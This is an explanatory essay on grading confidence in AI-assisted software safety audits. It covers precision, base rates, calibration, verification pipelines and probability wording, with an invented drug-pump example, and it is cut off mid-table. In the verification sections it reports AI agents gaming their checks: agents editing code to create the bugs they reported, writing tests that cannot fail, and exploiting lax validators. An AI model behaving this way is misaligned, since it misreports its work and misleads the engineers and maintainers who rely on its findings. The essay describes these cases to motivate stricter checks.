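# Confidence grading for AI-assisted safety audits of software systems

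## What an AI audit report claims and what a grade adds

A software safety audit is a search through a program or running system for flaws that could cause harm. For decades people did this work by hand, helped by scanners that match code against known bad patterns. AI agents now do a growing part of it. An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as file search and code execution. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that by October 2025 agents had discovered, confirmed and patched security flaws in real software without human intervention.

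An audit report is mostly a list of findings, each of which claims that a named part of a system has a stated flaw. AI agents produce findings faster than people can read them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May 2026, reviewers, nearly all of them from independent security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Some project maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Whoever receives such a list has to do triage, which means deciding whether each finding is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. A confidence grade on each finding should make triage quicker, but only if the reader knows exactly which claim the grade is about.

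### How an agent audits a system

*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the model forms a hypothesis about a flaw, picks a tool to test it, and revises the hypothesis based on the result. The model then reports the type of flaw, its location and the path through the code that leads to it. Companies that audit at scale run many agents inside a harness, the software that gives each agent its prompts and tools and passes results between stages.

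Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes an AI audit system in detail. Three agents first map a code repository and write down its architecture and a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and where. Hunter agents then each search for one class of flaw, compiling fragments of the code and trying to crash them in a sealed-off environment. Ordinary code, with no model involved, confirms that the files cited in each candidate finding exist and that the accompanying test and patch parse. A separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. Findings that pass both checks go to a second system, running on a different model, which removes duplicates, checks whether an attacker could trigger the flaw in production, and tests the proposed patch.

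The first system kept about 12,057 of the 20,799 raw candidates. Findings from another harness brought the pool to 13,841. The second system then removed 5,442 as duplicates and set aside 1,154 as misattributed or low-risk, which left 7,245 for engineers to act on. These figures count what passed Cloudflare's own filters, so they measure workload but don't show what share of the 7,245 findings is real.

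An agent can also audit a live deployment, with or without the source code. In *Inside AWS Security Agent* (2026), AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a system that signs in to a web application, scans it and works through a fixed list of attack types. The system then plans further attacks based on what it has found, for instance by combining an information leak with a way to gain extra privileges. Validators retry each exploit before the system scores its severity and writes the report. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) also lists as targets compiled programs without source code, smart contracts and cloud infrastructure configuration files.

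Any of these audits can give two different reports when run twice. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, the documentation for one such tool, warns users of this, and Cloudflare found that a single run of an early version of its system found only about half the bugs that several runs did. A finding therefore needs provenance, meaning a record of which system version was audited, what examined it and how, what evidence the finding rests on, and who checked the result. Anthropic's tool records in every report the exact version of the code, the effort setting, whether the scanned files included changes not yet committed to version control, and how thoroughly the run checked its results. A separate part of the report lists the areas the scan covered and those it left out.

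### Security flaws and other safety properties

A safety property is a statement that a system never does a specified harmful thing, or always does a specified protective one. "No outsider can read a patient's record" is a safety property that involves an attacker, and a breach of it is a security flaw. Many safety properties fail without an attacker. *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, published by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, lists a pump that reads one keystroke as several, so that a nurse enters 10 mL per hour and the device registers 100. The FDA also recorded the recall of an insulin pump app that dropped the decimal point when a user typed a dose below one unit without a leading zero.

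The difference between security and safety affects how far results from security audits apply to safety audits. Cloudflare's hunters must name an attacker and the boundary the attacker crosses before they can file a finding. This rule is sensible for security, but it would exclude the keystroke fault, which involves a tenfold error but no attacker. Security auditors also start with many rules already established, such as that a stranger should not be able to read the password file. For a pump, someone has to specify the safe rate and when it applies. One FDA research project, with the University of Pennsylvania and a Fraunhofer institute, develops reference specifications of this kind, which manufacturers can adapt to verify safety properties of their own pumps.

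"There is a flaw here" is also a much smaller claim than "this property always holds". One recorded run above the dose limit shows that a pump can exceed it, but to show that the pump never does, someone has to cover every command, in every order, under every fault the pump might meet. The FDA asks manufacturers to support this second kind of claim with a safety assurance case. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015) quotes the agency's 2014 guidance, which defines such a case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of valid scientific evidence" that the pump deals adequately with the hazards of its intended use. A list of findings, however long, is not such an argument. A reader given twenty high-confidence findings learns of twenty places where something is wrong, but very little about the rest of the pump.

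Suppose an agent audits the control software of a hospital drug pump. The pump takes commands over the hospital network and checks the requested rate against a dose limit for the drug before it starts the motor. If a command fails partway, for example because the connection drops, the pump retries it. The agent reports that the pump skips the dose limit check on retries. The retry routine sends the stored command straight to the motor, presumably because its programmer assumed the first attempt had already passed the check. If the first attempt failed before the check, the pump never compares the dose with the limit. The agent names the file and the software version, rates the flaw critical, describes it as new, and proposes a patch that moves the limit check into the routine that drives the motor. It bases all this on reading the code and has not reproduced the fault on a pump or in a simulator.

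### Five claims in one finding

The pump finding reads like a single statement, but it contains five claims, and different evidence would settle each of them.

| Claim | In the invented pump example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | A retried command gets to the motor without a limit check | A test on the named version in which a retried command above the limit runs |
| Normal or hostile use can reach it | Commands on a real ward do fail before the limit check | Network settings and logs, and a test on a pump set up as on the ward |
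| It is severe | The dose that gets through could injure a patient | The drugs in use, any mechanical cap on the rate, clinical judgement |
| It is new | The manufacturer has not already logged or fixed it | The manufacturer's list of known faults and its latest version |
| The proposed fix works | The patch closes the retry path and leaves legitimate doses alone | The test above, run again after the patch, plus a review of other routes to the motor |

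Auditors check the claim that a flaw exists more directly than any other claim in a report. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, for example, validates a flaw by trying to reproduce it in an isolated environment before users see it. Even when the reproduction succeeds, the behaviour may be intended. Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), a talk on the security company XBOW's attack-testing agents, gives the example of home storage servers whose makers deliberately let users read any file on the machine. An agent that reads such a file has demonstrated real behaviour but has not found a flaw.

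Whether anyone can reach the flaw often depends on facts that are not in the code. Anthropic asks users of its Claude Security product to supply how they deploy the code, who has access to it and which risks they have accepted. Cloudflare uses an agent to search internal wikis, tickets and configuration, so that engineers can tell a flaw that an attacker could use today from one that is real but dormant. A flaw can also be real without being severe. In the Glasswing sample, reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the flaws as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Novelty matters too, because a correct finding may be of no use to an engineer who already has a ticket open for the same flaw. Cloudflare removed 5,442 duplicates, which were 39% of its pool.

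The proposed fix is a claim about code that is not yet in the product, so evidence for the flaw does little to support it. Lbath and colleagues treat finding a flaw, validating it, patching it and validating the patch as separate tasks, each with its own criterion for correctness. A patch has to remove the cause of the flaw without breaking the software, and they consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient. They also cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes written by people failed to remove the flaw completely.

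One grade for the whole bundle hides all of this. Suppose each of the five claims has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. An auditor could correctly report the same finding as "90% confident" or "59% confident", and a reader who saw only the number could not tell whether it covered one claim or all five. The reader also would not know what to do next. Running a test is useful if the pump flaw's existence is in doubt, but if the flaw almost certainly exists and nobody knows whether it can occur on a ward, the useful step is to call the hospital.

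The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's standard scale for severity, long included a single label for how far to believe a report. *Report Confidence*, published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, preserves the definitions. In the oldest version, "Unconfirmed" meant a single source or several conflicting ones, "Uncorroborated" meant several unofficial sources, and "Confirmed" meant that the vendor had acknowledged the flaw or that some other event, such as the publication of a working exploit, had put it beyond doubt. This one scale combined who reported the flaw, how many sources agreed and whether anyone had reproduced it. The later version puts more emphasis on root cause and reproduction, but "Confirmed" still covers either a vendor's acknowledgement or a working demonstration. CVSS 4.0 dropped the metric, according to Qualys'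 *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023).

Newer products have brought confidence labels back, some with the same problem. In the record format that AWS documents for findings, the confidence field takes the values FALSE_POSITIVE, UNCONFIRMED, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. These appear to mix a verdict (FALSE_POSITIVE), a state of checking (UNCONFIRMED) and three degrees of belief. Anthropic's scanning tool at least gives severity (how bad) and confidence (how likely) in separate fields.

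### Precision, base rates and calibration

Two kinds of error limit how much a reader can rely on an audit. A false positive is a reported flaw that is not real, and a false negative is a real flaw that the audit missed. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Recall is the share of real flaws that the audit reports. An agent that reports only one flaw, which is real, and misses ninety-nine others has 100% precision and 1% recall.

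Precision is far easier to measure than recall, because people can check the findings they receive, while nobody has a list of all the flaws in a real program. Lbath and colleagues rate agents by precision for this reason, and Cloudflare declines to state a false-negative rate. Comparing two methods can reveal some of what one of them misses. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), a model looking directly for ordinary bugs in eleven web applications found 1,824 that a test could reproduce. A second method, in which agents set up the code for a tool that reasons about many possible inputs at once, found only 221, but the direct search had missed a third of those. The direct search's recall was therefore below 100%, though the comparison can't show how far below.

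How trustworthy a report is also depends on the base rate, which is how common real flaws are among the places examined, before any report. Take 1,000 places in a program, of which 10 contain a real flaw. The agent detects 90% of real flaws and raises a false alarm at 5% of the sound places. It reports 9 of the 10 real flaws. It also reports 5% of the other 990 places, which is about 50. The reader receives some 59 findings, of which 9 are real, so precision is about 15%. In general, with base rate r, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

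precision = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f).

An agent with 90% detection and 5% false alarms will raise about 50 false alarms across the 990 sound places, so it is right much less often than the nine times in ten that many people would guess. Dolan-Gavitt makes the same point with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Dolan-Gavitt argues that because vulnerabilities are rare, a checker has to be extremely accurate or nearly everything it reports will be false.

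The formula also shows which improvements raise precision most. Raising detection from 90% to 100% in the example lifts precision only from 15% to about 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% lifts it to about 65%, which is why so many agents are used only to disprove findings. The choice of code to audit matters just as much. If 100 of the 1,000 places had real flaws, the original agent would reach 67% precision, so a figure measured on neglected code may overstate how precise the agent will be on code that experts have reviewed for years. Real audits are less tidy than this calculation, because code does not divide neatly into places and the base rate is usually a guess.

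When findings carry stated probabilities, an audit can also be measured on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of real findings, so about 80% of the findings marked 80% should prove real. It helps a reader decide how far down the list to read. Discrimination is the ability to give real findings higher confidence than false ones, which helps a reader choose which to read first. An agent can have either without the other. If it marked each of the 59 findings above at 15%, it would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a reader choose where to start. If it marked the 9 real ones at 60% and the 50 false ones at 55%, it would rank every real finding above every false one, but a reader who took the probabilities at face value would expect more than 30 real flaws.

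### Three positions

There are three main proposals for how to mark findings. The first is to report only what a check has verified, which Dolan-Gavitt favors for the many kinds of flaw that ordinary, non-AI code can confirm. The second is to attach a probability to every finding. *The End of Code Review* (2026) makes a similar proposal, that reviewing agents abstain when unsure and otherwise state a confidence that matches how often they are right. The third is to grade the auditor and the finding separately, as in the Admiralty Code, which grades intelligence with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

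The pump finding is plausible and could matter a great deal, but nobody has reproduced it, so the proposals disagree on whether it belongs in the report at all. They also disagree on whether the agent's own probability would track its errors closely enough to be worth printing, and whether the agent's past record should influence a reader who can already see the evidence for this finding. Finally, they make different assumptions about readers, who may use a finer grade to decide what to check or may simply look for the word "high".

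## The case for reporting only verified findings

People who want audits to report only verified findings do not trust an AI model to judge its own work. Dolan-Gavitt told the Black Hat security conference in 2025 that asking a model whether a flaw was real gave very high false-positive rates. Letting the agent run commands did not solve the problem. One agent claimed to have read a server's password file, but a quoting mistake in its command had made it read the one on its own machine instead.

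XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt's company, therefore requires the agent to supply evidence in a set form, which ordinary code with no AI in it then checks. With this approach, called deterministic validation, the same evidence should get the same verdict every time, and anyone can read the rules. The method works because confirming a vulnerability is often far easier than finding one. An agent may spend hours looking for a way into a system, but confirming that it got in can be as simple as comparing two strings. Whoever receives the finding can rerun the comparison without having to decide how far to trust the model.

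Dolan-Gavitt allowed that models might one day check themselves reliably, citing the gold-medal results that Google and OpenAI had just achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that verified their own answers. A year later, companies were still building separate checks. InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026) describes an open-source set of agents that finds, validates and reproduces flaws. Google says it built Mantis because conventional AI code scanning reported so many false and invented flaws.

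### What a marker or a crash can settle

The simplest evidence is a planted marker. Before the audit, the tester puts a long random string somewhere an outsider should never be able to read, such as a file outside the public part of a web server, a database table or another user's private profile. If the agent attacks the system and returns the string, it reached data it should not have, because the string is too hard to guess. XBOW's markers contain a UUID, a standard identifier whose usual random form has 122 random bits, so a blind guess has about one chance in 5 × 10^36 of being right.

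Mistakes in the set-up can still make verified findings misleading. When Dolan-Gavitt's team attacked public software packages in bulk, they learned to change the default passwords first, because otherwise agents collected many markers by logging in as the administrator. Those markers proved only that the agent had got in through a password the testers had left in place.

A reproducible crash serves the same purpose for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. The tester builds the program with a tool that checks every memory access, halts the program at the first bad one and records where it happened. The agent supplies an input, and the checking code runs the program on it. If the program halts at the stated place each time, this build mishandles this input, regardless of whether the agent's explanation is right. The crash does not show that such an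 input can arrive from outside. If the agent compiled only a fragment of the program, the rest of the program might have rejected the input.

The evidence required depends on the flaw. For one kind of database flaw, XBOW's validator requires the agent to supply two requests that should delay the server by different amounts. The validator then sends both requests itself and measures the difference in delay. Agents suit this arrangement because they can adapt the requests to a particular site while the check stays the same.

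Someone still has to decide how strict the check should be. Suppose an agent claims that an outsider can read any file on a server. A validator could accept a single request that returns a well-known system file, but this would let more false claims through. It could instead require a small program that returns whichever file the validator names. Such a program is much harder to fake, but requiring one would reject some real flaws, such as one that exposes only a few files.

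Agents also exploit lax checks. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases, all involving a web flaw in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser. In the first, the team had forgotten to check the type of address the agent submitted, and the agent passed by submitting an address that was itself a script. In the second, the team had switched off one of the browser's protections, and the agent used this to rewrite the browser's history. In the third, the team had accepted as proof a line in the browser's log, which was too easy to produce. A verified finding is therefore only as reliable as the check behind it, and the provenance record should name that check.

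### Two pipelines that demand proof

Cloudflare's audit system grew out of a set of instructions, about 450 lines long, for auditing one code repository in one session. Hunter agents searched for flaws, and validator agents tried to disprove each finding. Findings they could not disprove went into a structured file, which ordinary code checked against a schema, a fixed description of the fields each finding must contain. A schema check catches missing or malformed entries but not false findings, so a fresh agent then compared every finding with the source code again.

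The larger system that followed kept these steps and added rules about evidence, because the agents had produced bogus findings. Some edited the source code until their exploit worked, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that could not fail, such as one showing that a function for executing commands does execute commands. Cloudflare now requires a proof of concept, a small working demonstration of the flaw, with every confirmed finding, and treats any finding without a working one as fake. The agent must write the proof of concept as a test that runs on the original, unedited code.

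In practice the rule is a little softer, because plausible findings that someone still needs to reproduce by hand go into a separate category, "needs repro". Agents can also put whatever they lack on a wishlist, and the system reruns the task once a person has supplied it. By June 2026 they had written to the list 25,472 times across 128 repositories. One entry asked for a virtual machine with a particular operating system to confirm a demonstration end to end. The 8,742 raw candidates that did not make it through the first system include these unreproduced findings, duplicates and candidates that Cloudflare routed elsewhere, as well as findings that a validator disproved, so that number is not a count of false positives.

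The share of candidates that Cloudflare's validators reject fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes the drop to better background information from the agents that map the code before the search. But more lenient validators would produce the same drop, and only a trial on findings already known to be true or false could distinguish the two explanations.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, from May 2026, describes a system codenamed MDASH that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. It first indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker might get in. Auditor agents then scan the code and attach a hypothesis and evidence to each candidate flaw. Debater agents argue both sides of whether an attacker could reach and exploit each candidate. The system then merges duplicates and tries to prove each remaining candidate by building and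 running an input that should trigger the flaw.

The debate can only make a finding more or less credible. Microsoft treats a candidate finding as more credible when the debater fails to refute it, but the proof comes from the last stage, which applies only "where the bug class admits it". Microsoft says that a finding without proof is in practice "an entry on a triage backlog".

Proving a flaw can also take knowledge that a general model lacks. Many suspected flaws in CLFS, the part of Windows that manages certain log files, looked interesting until someone tried to build a log file that would trigger them. Microsoft's engineers wrote a plug-in that uses the file format and the order of the early checks to get an input to the suspected flaw. A maker of drug pumps or railway brakes would have to write its own equivalent, and few have a team like Microsoft's.

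Microsoft validates findings before reporting them because every finding in its code goes to a particular team. The company says "There is no quiet drawer for speculative findings", and a false alarm in the core of Windows takes time from people who are hard to replace. According to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark advancing security at AI speed* (2026), validated findings appear as alerts in the code-scanning tool that developers already use. A developer who gets a few false alerts there may start to ignore the true ones.

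### People as checkers

Some organisations have a person check an agent's findings before reporting them. Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, interviews Peter Stöckli of GitHub Security Lab, which uses agents to audit open-source software. A researcher there validates every report by hand and includes a proof of concept. The researchers usually send reports from their own accounts, so that maintainers know whom to ask, and they help to write and test the fix. Stöckli says that maintainers fix 95% of what the lab reports and believes that these practices together contribute to that rate. It is hard to say how much the checking contributes, since the researchers also help with the fixes.

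A human checker can also judge whether the behaviour is intended, which a marker or a crash does not show. In Stöckli's example, a function that runs commands may be doing what the software library's developers intended. The lab's agents record what each component is for before they look for flaws, and a researcher reviews what they report.

Another argument is fairness. An AI company or research lab can produce a hundred findings in an afternoon, and a volunteer maintainer loses time on each false one. Stöckli wants the company or lab to spend that time instead.

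Checking findings before reporting them can greatly reduce the number that maintainers receive. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw MDASH findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one raw finding in twenty became a report, and each project received an average of about 16 reports instead of more than 300. The remaining findings were not necessarily false, since merging duplicates and dropping trivial flaws also shorten a list.

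There are not enough people to check every finding. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws from about six months of scanning, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects can now continue receiving only reports that a person has reviewed, or sign up for a faster Anthropic service that sends reports straight from the model. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the guide to the faster service, recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

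Early results suggest that strong models have made human checks less necessary than they were in 2025. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The trial did not cover findings rated less severe, and Anthropic warns that reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a project considers a security problem.

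These results weaken the case for requiring human review before a finding is reported more than they weaken the case for requiring proof. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. But he singled out reports with a working exploit attached, which an engineer "can verify right away".

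Anthropic also ties its disclosure deadline to verification. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic sets no such deadline for an unreviewed finding, but the 90 days may begin once it has validated the finding and told the maintainers. Maintainers can act on whether a finding has been validated without interpreting a word like "high".

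### The ladder that CVSS dropped

The CVSS severity standard once included a metric for this kind of status, called Report Confidence, which roughly ranked findings by how well they had been verified, from "Unconfirmed" to "Confirmed". The pump finding, with one agent as its only source, would start as "Unconfirmed", and a published demonstration would raise it to "Confirmed".

FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, presented the removal of the Report Confidence metric in version 4.0 as part of simplifying the metrics that change over time. The metric's small effect on scores may have been another reason, though this is an inference. In version 3.1, it multiplied the severity score by a factor ranging from 0.92 for the least certain reports to 1.00 for confirmed ones. A flaw with a base score of 9.8 out of 10 still scored 9.1 at the lowest confidence level, which counted as critical.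 Leaving the field blank had the same effect as choosing "Confirmed". Scorers therefore had little reason to fill it in, or readers to look at it.

The multiplier also combined severity with confidence, so an unverified critical flaw was scored like a slightly milder one. Such a flaw may be critical or may not exist, and no single severity score can express that. Version 4.0 keeps a metric for whether an exploit is publicly available or already in use, but this measures the threat from attackers, not the reliability of the report. People who want only verified findings reported think the ladder was useful but didn't belong in the severity score. They would keep the status as a separate label or use it to decide what goes into the report.

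### What the filter holds back

Reporting only findings that someone can reproduce will leave out some real flaws. Leano (2026) argues in *Xint's False Positive Rate* that a team with no false positives is probably missing real flaws. Near-misses, and code that is safe in one configuration but not in another, deserve an engineer's attention even if a strict test counts them as false. When findings arrive by the hundred, Leano would rather sort them using solid confidence scores and estimates of impact. Leano writes for a security company whose scanner ranks findings by severity without requiring a working exploit for each. The company has an obvious interest in this view, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

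Xint's own figures show how hard it is to avoid using reproduction as the standard. Its scan of OpenSSL flagged 411 possible flaws, 17 of them critical, and a researcher produced a working demonstration for 14 of the 17. Xint counts the other three as false positives, along with 4 of the 21 most severe findings in Ghostscript, a document-processing program, and 6 of 27 in the database Postgres. That is 13 of 65, or 20%, across the three scans. But each test usually took only 15 to 20 minutes, and Xint would also have counted a real flaw as false if the researcher failed to trigger it. If Leano is right that some real flaws are hard to reproduce, some of those 13 may be real, in which case Xint's true false-positive rate is lower than its published rate.

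Timing is one reason a real flaw may not reproduce. Microsoft describes two flaws it rated critical, both found by MDASH in Windows networking code. Two network packets trigger one of them every time. The other appears only if a different part of the system releases a piece of memory within a narrow window of time. If a flaw appears with probability p on each attempt, a tester needs roughly 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If p is one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 attempts, and a validator that stops after a hundred will almost certainly reject the finding.

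The checking system can also reject valid results. On CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws, MDASH succeeded in 88.45% of cases. Microsoft reviewed the failures and found that some were otherwise sound reproductions in which the agent had prepared its input for one testing tool but the benchmark required another tool's format.

The loss is easy to overlook because it barely affects precision. The agent in the earlier example reports nine of ten real flaws along with 50 false ones. If a validator reproduces eight of the nine and wrongly passes one of the 50, precision rises from 15% to 89%. The reader loses one real flaw but is spared 49 false alarms, which is an excellent trade. But if no available test can confirm four of the nine real flaws, and the validator reproduces the other five and again passes one false one, the list shrinks to six findings.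 Precision is still 83%, but recall has fallen from 90% before filtering to 50%.

The real flaws that a filter removes also tend to be of the same few kinds. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that hand-planted markers suit breaches of confidentiality, where someone sees what they should not. The talk lists two kinds of flaw that are hard to check automatically. One lets a user open another user's records by changing a reference to them, and the other breaks a rule of the business that the software serves. Of the 174 flaws that XBOW reported from its bulk search, 46% were of a single web-related type that a browser can confirm automatically. A search that counts only what its validators can confirm would overrepresent such flaws, though this type may also be the most common in the packages XBOW attacked.

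Outside security the gap is wider, because many safety properties have no mechanical test for a violation. For example, a pump's alarm should always sound early enough for a nurse to act. Code can measure the delay, but someone has to decide how long a delay is acceptable, including on a busy ward at night. A clinician should also always be able to tell from the screen which drug is running. Testing this requires watching people use the pump, and a few errors among fifty users don't clearly establish whether the screen is safe. An auditor who reported only what code can verify could say little about either property, and readers might take the omission to mean that the pump is safe.

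Few defenders of verification argue for reporting only verified findings. Dolan-Gavitt claims only that code can confirm many kinds of flaw without AI assistance. Cloudflare puts plausible findings it has not reproduced in a separate category, and Microsoft keeps a backlog. More accurately, their position is that unverified findings should be kept separate until someone has checked them. This answers the objection that verification discards real flaws, as long as someone eventually checks those findings.

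### The pump finding under this rule

This method suits the invented finding about the drug pump, that a retried command skips the dose limit check, because the safety property is a comparison of two numbers. A short program can record every rate the pump software sends to the motor and compare it with the drug's limit. This program serves the same purpose as a planted marker. The tester loads the named software version into a simulator, sets a limit of 10 mL per hour and sends a command for 50 mL per hour, cutting the connection just before the limit check. If the pump retries the command and the program records 50 mL per hour at the motor, that version has the flaw.

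The test needs two control runs. In one, the tester sends the command for 50 without cutting the connection, and the pump should refuse it. Without this check, an agent could "prove" the flaw on a simulator with no limit set. In the other, the tester interrupts a command for 5, which the pump should carry out on the retry. If it does not, the simulator may not handle retries, and failing to reproduce the flaw would not be evidence that the flaw is absent. The agent must not be able to edit the pump software, the limit or the recorder. A person who knows the design also has to rule out intended behaviour, since some pumps let a clinician confirm a dose above an advisory limit.

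The same runs can test the patch. Cloudflare's system accepts a fix automatically only if the test for the flaw fails before the patch and passes after it, and a person must still review the change before it is merged. Once the pump is patched, the interrupted command for 50 should no longer reach the motor, and the interrupted command for 5 should still work. These tests don't show how often commands fail at that moment on a real ward or what a fivefold dose would do to a patient.

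If the manufacturer has no simulator, Cloudflare's rule would keep the finding out of the report, even though an engineer could open the named file and see within minutes whether the retry routine calls the limit check. Reading the code is weaker evidence than a test, because the motor's own controller might contain a second check, but it is much better than no evidence. The finding also deserves some weight before anyone tests it, because Stöckli told Zorz that language models are especially good at spotting inconsistencies, such as an access check present on most routes into a program but missing on one. A dose limit that applies to first attempts but not to retries is the same sort of inconsistency.

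Building the simulator would show whether a finding is real, and for a device that can kill a patient it is probably worth the money. But a manufacturer with one simulator and forty untested findings has to decide which to test first, so it needs some idea of how likely each one is to be real.

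## The case for attaching a probability to every finding

Suppose the pump manufacturer has forty untested findings, and an auditor has marked ten as 90% likely to be real, ten as 60% and twenty as 20%. If those figures are well calibrated, the three groups should contain about 9, 6 and 4 real flaws. Each finding in the last group is probably false, and a manufacturer who saw only verified findings would be unlikely to hear of any of them. With the probabilities, the manufacturer can expect about four real flaws among those twenty and decide whether to look for them.

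Leano, whose company Xint sells a scanner that ranks unproven findings, argues that a working exploit helps to set priorities among a few findings, but that requiring one becomes "a harsh filter" when there are dozens or hundreds. Engineers mainly need convincing evidence of the impact and help with the fix. Leano also concedes that Xint's published false-positive rate comes from its most severe findings and may not hold for the rest. If each finding had its own probability, readers would not have to apply one average to the whole list.

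Probabilities also help a reader decide what to test. Suppose a fix takes four days of engineering, a test takes one day, and the test is always right. Fixing without testing takes four days. Testing first takes 1 + 4p days on average, where p is the probability that the flaw is real, so it saves time only if p is below 75%. On these figures, the manufacturer should fix the ten findings at 90% straight away and use the simulator to test the others. It should test the most severe of those first, so a 20% chance of a fatal overdose comes before a 60% chance of a misaligned icon.

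Finally, people can score a probability once they know the answer. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a real finding counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. A finding marked 90% scores 0.01 if it proves real and 0.81 if it proves false. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If the auditor's honest estimate is 60%, writing 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while writing 90% gives 0.33. Nobody can score "this may be a problem" this way. All these benefits depend on whether AI agents can supply good probabilities, which is a question for experiments.

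### "A serious possibility"

Intelligence analysts had trouble expressing likelihood in words long before software auditors did. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement agreed among the intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, recalled in his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds.

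Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all worked on and approved the same sentence without noticing that they disagreed about how likely an attack was.

Kent pointed out that analysts used "could" both for something that might happen and for something a country was capable of doing. Audit reports can be misunderstood in the same way. "The pump could skip the limit check" may mean that the code allows the pump to skip the check under some conditions, or that the auditor is not sure whether it does.

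Kent and a colleague tried to give such words fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but found that their evidence couldn't justify such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and defined five levels: almost certain (about 93%), probable (75%), chances about even (50%), probably not (30%) and almost certainly not (7%), each with a margin on either side. They reserved "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

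This use of "possible" would be worth copying in audits. If an agent suspects a flaw that depends on an undocumented motor controller, there may be no sensible basis for a number. A made-up 50% would look the same as a considered one, so the report should say that there is no estimate and why.

Kent's scale never became official in his time. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that it gave language a bogus precision. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and nagged people instead.

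### The seven-step scale

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale for expressing probability. It appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive gives analysts two sets of terms and strongly discourages mixing them.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
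|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A shared scale like this would have exposed the disagreement on Kent's board, but it is coarse for ranking audit findings. A finding at 45% is more than twice as likely to be real as one at 20%, yet both can be called "unlikely". In the earlier example of an agent with 15% precision, an auditor who knew nothing more about the individual findings would have to call all 59 "very unlikely", including the nine real ones.

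*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reports that the scales organisations use to define probability words vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them. It proposes basing the definitions on evidence of how people use the words.

### Words, numbers or both

A scale works only if readers understand its words as defined. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writer meant in each. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the ICD 203 table, a third could hover over the term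 to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

Wintle and colleagues mainly measured how much a reader's range overlapped with the official one, dividing the range the two shared by the total range they covered. This gives a lower score to a reader who is more precise than the scale. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely inside the official 55–80%, but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021) therefore re-analysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, measuring how much of the reader's range fell inside the official one. The same reader scores 100% on that measure.

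| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Words and a link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Words and a pop-up range | 40% | 60% | 65% |
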